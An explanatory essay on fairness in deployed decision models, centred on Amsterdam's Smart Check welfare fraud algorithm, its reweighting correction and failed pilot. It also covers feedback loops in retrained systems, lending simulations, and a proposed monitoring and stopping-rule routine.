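A model can pass every test on past records and still treat people unfairly once an organisation relies on it. New applicants may differ from the people in the records, and the model's decisions can change who applies next. Amsterdam ran into the first problem with Smart Check, its welfare model. The city disclosed the code and ran journalists' tests on its own data, so Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* could follow the model from training to a trial on real applicants. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that little research shows what public-sector systems do once organisations use them.

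### What Amsterdam built

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and passes suspicious applications to investigators. The investigators can request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. They find no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations, according to figures from a city official in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first check. The city wanted fewer investigations, with more of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups.

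The model used 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The features did not include gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the application had been "investigation-worthy". City staff admitted that this label was open to interpretation, so any prejudice in their earlier judgements could have passed into the model.

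Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |

Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, those who were not Dutch were far more likely to face an investigation than those who were. But flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. Both results are possible because the groups had different base rates, with 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of the others not needing investigation. These percentages come from dividing each group's false positive share by its false positive rate.

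The city chose to equalise the false positive share. It reasoned that needless investigations do harm, so every group should bear the same burden of them. It rejected the false discovery rate because it saw this as a measure of efficiency that captures little of the effect on vulnerable groups. The false positive share is also more practical than the false positive rate, because the city can calculate it by investigating only the people the model flags. Calculating the false positive rate also requires knowing how many unflagged applicants had done nothing wrong.

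Even if the model had wrongly flagged the same share of each group, innocent people in the two groups would have faced different risks of being flagged. If that share had been 15%, the false positive rate would have been 15/53, or 28%, for Dutch applicants and 15/40, or about 37%, for the others.

### The correction and the pilot

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions and found the opposite pattern, with more wrongful flags for women and Dutch nationals.

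To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data so that nationality and label were unrelated. It gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality who had needed investigation and applicants with a non-Western nationality who had not, and less weight to everyone else. Afterwards, the false positive shares were nearly equal for Western and non-Western nationalities. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

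In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model in a live pilot. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while *Researchworthiness*, in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, gives April to July. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at identifying applications that warranted one. In November the city official in charge of social affairs ended the project, which had cost roughly €500,000.

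### What could have gone wrong

The people in the training data differed from those the model later assessed. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The data also covered only people whom someone had already decided to investigate.

The first model caught about 44% of the Dutch applicants who needed investigating and wrongly flagged 26% of those who did not. Among 1,000 applicants of whom 70 need investigating, the same rates would produce 31 justified flags and about 240 unjustified ones. Caseworkers who flagged 7% of the same applicants would send only 70 people to the investigators.

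A lower base rate doesn't explain why the bias changed direction, though. The model with equal false positive shares had false positive rates of 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch applicants. If nearly everyone in both groups were innocent, it would wrongly flag a larger share of the non-Dutch applicants, but the pilot found the opposite. The applicants must have differed in other ways too, or something else caused the change.

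The cut-off was probably too low. Lighthouse Reports infers this from the large number of false positives compared with false negatives, and considers it easy to fix, unlike the new bias. But the cut-off and the bias may be connected, because the gap between two groups' false positive rates can reverse as the cut-off moves. Suppose 20% of innocent Dutch applicants score above 0.5 and 5% score above 0.7, while the figures for innocent non-Dutch applicants are 15% and 8%. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 would then shift the higher false positive rate from Dutch to non-Dutch applicants.

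Chance may account for some of the change. Suppose the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 11% of the women and 9% of the men. Women would be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the gap would be 2 percentage points with a margin of error of 3. If both rates were twice as high, women would still be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the gap would be 4 points, about as large as its margin of error. The 22% figure alone therefore isn't enough to establish that the model was biased against women.

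The correction also covered only nationality. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the reweighting widened that gap. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model corrected for migrants in general could still discriminate against migrant women.

Reweighting can move errors from one group to another, even for the attribute it targets. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) simulated medical screening with accurate labels. In one set-up, 13.5% of a minority and 10% of everyone else had the condition. Reweighting raised the minority's miss rate by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority members. Roughly three quarters of the improvement in parity came from this increase, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

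In Amsterdam a flag is a burden, so the same shift would send fewer people from the group with more recorded problems to investigators, and more from the other group. That matches the direction of the pilot's results. If non-Dutch and Dutch applicants differed less in the pilot than in the training data, a correction sized for the training data would also have been too strong. The published results can't separate this explanation from the others.

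### Whether closing one gap must widen another

The incompatibility result rules out exact equality on several fairness measures at once, but it does not rule out narrowing all the gaps together. Lighthouse Reports overstates the result when it compares fairness work to whack-a-mole and says that reducing bias on one definition is mathematically guaranteed to increase it on another.

Amsterdam's figures provide a counterexample. If the city had found information that let the first model halve its wrongful flags in each group without losing any justified ones, the gap in false positive rates would have fallen from 18 percentage points to 9. The gap in false discovery rates would have fallen from 6.3 to 4.7, and the gap in the share flagged from 18.5 to 16.5.

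The city did not have such information, and when it reweighted the existing data, the gap in false discovery rates grew because of the method and data it used. The method and data also explain the result for parents. The city could have included them in the correction, but dividing 3,400 records into more groups would have made the weights less reliable.

### Relying on the city's calculations

European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the journalists instead sent their code to officials, who ran it and returned totals. The totals covered eight characteristics, including gender, nationality, parenthood and three age limits, for the model before and after reweighting.

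This arrangement let outsiders test a system they could not otherwise have examined, but they had to trust the city's numbers. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of tampering, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. However, the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its earlier bias report by more than rounding could explain. Because the totals for women and for non-Dutch applicants were separate, outsiders also couldn't tell how the model treated non-Dutch women.

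Accounts of the pilot conflict on whether a human also checked the applications. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' check, leaving nothing to compare it with, while the Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application at the same time. If there was no parallel check, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

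### When badly served people leave

Amsterdam stopped before it could retrain the model on the pilot's results. Systems that developers retrain regularly have a further problem, because each version affects the data for the next. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied services that people can stop using, such as speech recognition. In the simplest version of their model, people leave in proportion to the errors they experience:

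users next round = users × (1 − error rate) + newcomers.

In an example with invented figures, a service starts with 800 users in group A and 200 in group B, and each round brings 80 newcomers to A and 20 to B. The error rates are 10% for A and 40% for B. After one round, A has 800 × 0.9 + 80 = 800 users and B has 200 × 0.6 + 20 = 140. B now counts for less in the average loss, so suppose retraining lowers A's error rate to 9% and raises B's to 50%. After the second round, A has 808 users and B has 90, and the next retraining moves the error rates to 8% for A and 60% for B.

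| | Users in A | Users in B | B's share | A's error rate | B's error rate | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 800 | 200 | 20% | 10% | 40% | 16.0% |
| After one round | 800 | 140 | 15% | 9% | 50% | 15.1% |
| After two rounds | 808 | 90 | 10% | 8% | 60% | 13.2% |

The overall error rate falls throughout, partly because the people who experienced the most errors have left. A company that tracked only this figure would conclude that its service was improving for everyone.

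Groups can become unequal even if they start out equal. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of the same size that a single classifier could serve well. Random differences eventually left one group slightly smaller, and each retraining then favoured the larger one a little more. In most runs, the smaller group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. They prove that equal treatment is unstable in this way if improving the model for one group makes it sufficiently worse for the other, and if whether people keep using the system depends strongly enough on its errors.

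Their remedy does not require knowing which group anyone belongs to. Training ignores every example whose loss is below a threshold, η, and squares the amount by which each remaining loss exceeds it. If η is 0.5, losses of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.5 become 0, 0.04 and 1, so the worst-served people have by far the most influence. In the simulation, this kept the smaller group's accuracy at about 80%.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested their method on an autocomplete system for tweets, using 1,000 responses from online workers. When people typing tweets in African-American English were in the minority, the method raised the share of them who said they would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. The researchers assigned each worker a dialect at random, whether or not the worker spoke it, and simulated the later rounds from the workers' answers. They consider the method unsuitable for decisions about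 loans, crime or admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination. The method can also give too much weight to incorrect records.

*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) extends the idea to loans and jobs, where people may stop applying after a rejection even if the model was right about them. Welfare applicants have less freedom to leave, but the records a city keeps can create a similar loop. If the city investigates only the people its model flags and then trains on the outcomes, the training data will never include the cases the model missed.

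### Costs that appear later

Decisions can also change people who stay. As described earlier, Valdrighi and colleagues show that these changes can make a fairer lending policy better for both sides.

In simulations with US credit scores, the researchers measured unfairness by the rejection rate of the worse-off group. A default lowered a borrower's score by 150 points and a rejection lowered it by 50. The fairness weight, λ, ran from 0, which ignores fairness, to 1, which ignores the lender's loss. The researchers varied how much repayment raised the score and looked for the value of λ below which some fairer policy would have been at least as good for both sides and better for one.

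| Rise in score after repayment | Lowest λ worth choosing | Cut-off for Black applicants at that λ |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 points | 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 points | 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 points | 0.27 | about 550 |

The best cut-off for the lender on past data was about 655. The cut-off for white applicants did not change. The more a repaid loan helps a borrower, the more the lender loses by ignoring fairness.

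A lender that monitors accuracy should also track borrowers' scores, since its accuracy can rise because borrowers are worse off. This happened in a simulation where repayment never raised a score and default lowered it by 150 points. The simulation covers a single round of decisions, so it does not show whether the gains last.

### A monitoring routine

Some organisations should decide against a trial. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients, called for the project to end before the pilot, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls for a ban on risk profiling in social security, policing and migration. It argues that technical corrections can't remove biases that come from society, and that profiling targets people for resembling past offenders. *Risicoprofilering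 heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), a report by an independent Dutch committee, would instead allow profiling for welfare checks under strict conditions. Monitoring can measure a system's errors, but it can't settle whether it is acceptable to investigate someone because of other people's behaviour.

If the organisation goes ahead, it should begin with a trial that affects no one. The model scores current applications while staff decide them as usual. Experts then examine the flagged cases and a random sample of the rest, without knowing which are which, so that the team can count missed cases as well as false alarms. The team should use this trial to set the cut-off, because the training data may have a very different base rate, and then check the result on a second batch of applications. Amsterdam's first trial exposed the bias against migrants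 before it could harm anyone, but the corrected model behaved differently on new applicants.

The team should report results with margins of error for all groups, even those it did not try to help, and calculate beforehand how many people the test needs. If the model wrongly flags about 10% of each group, reducing the margin of error on the difference between two groups' rates to 2 percentage points takes roughly 1,700 people per group, more than Amsterdam's whole pilot included. For a service that people can leave, the team should also count departures by group and compare current users with everyone who has ever joined.

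Once the model affects real decisions, the old process should keep running alongside it. Staff could assess a random share of applications without seeing the score, and investigators should not know whether a person or the model referred a case. The team can then tell whether a change comes from the model or from a different mix of applicants. El Aazani and colleagues also recommend combining profiling with expert selection and random checks to break feedback loops. Most people investigated through random checks will have done nothing wrong, so the sample should be no larger than the team needs.

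The organisation should write down its stopping rules before it sees any results. A rule might end the pilot if the whole 95% interval for a gap lies above 3 percentage points, or if the model leads to more investigations than caseworkers do without finding more justified cases. A separate rule should apply if the evidence is still unclear after the planned number of applications. Amsterdam's project manager wanted about 12 more months of testing, while the official in charge thought the pilot would be hard to justify. A rule agreed in advance could have settled how much evidence was enough.

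The rules should also limit how often the team checks. If there is no real gap and each of ten separate batches has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The team can require stronger evidence at each check, or confirm an alarm on a new batch before acting, but it should pause the system immediately if people are suffering serious harm.

A stopping rule also has to specify what will replace the model. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An audit of 9 algorithms used by the Dutch government* (2022) warns that withdrawing an algorithm can also create risks, because staff then have to do more work by hand. Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers, whose decisions its own test had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.
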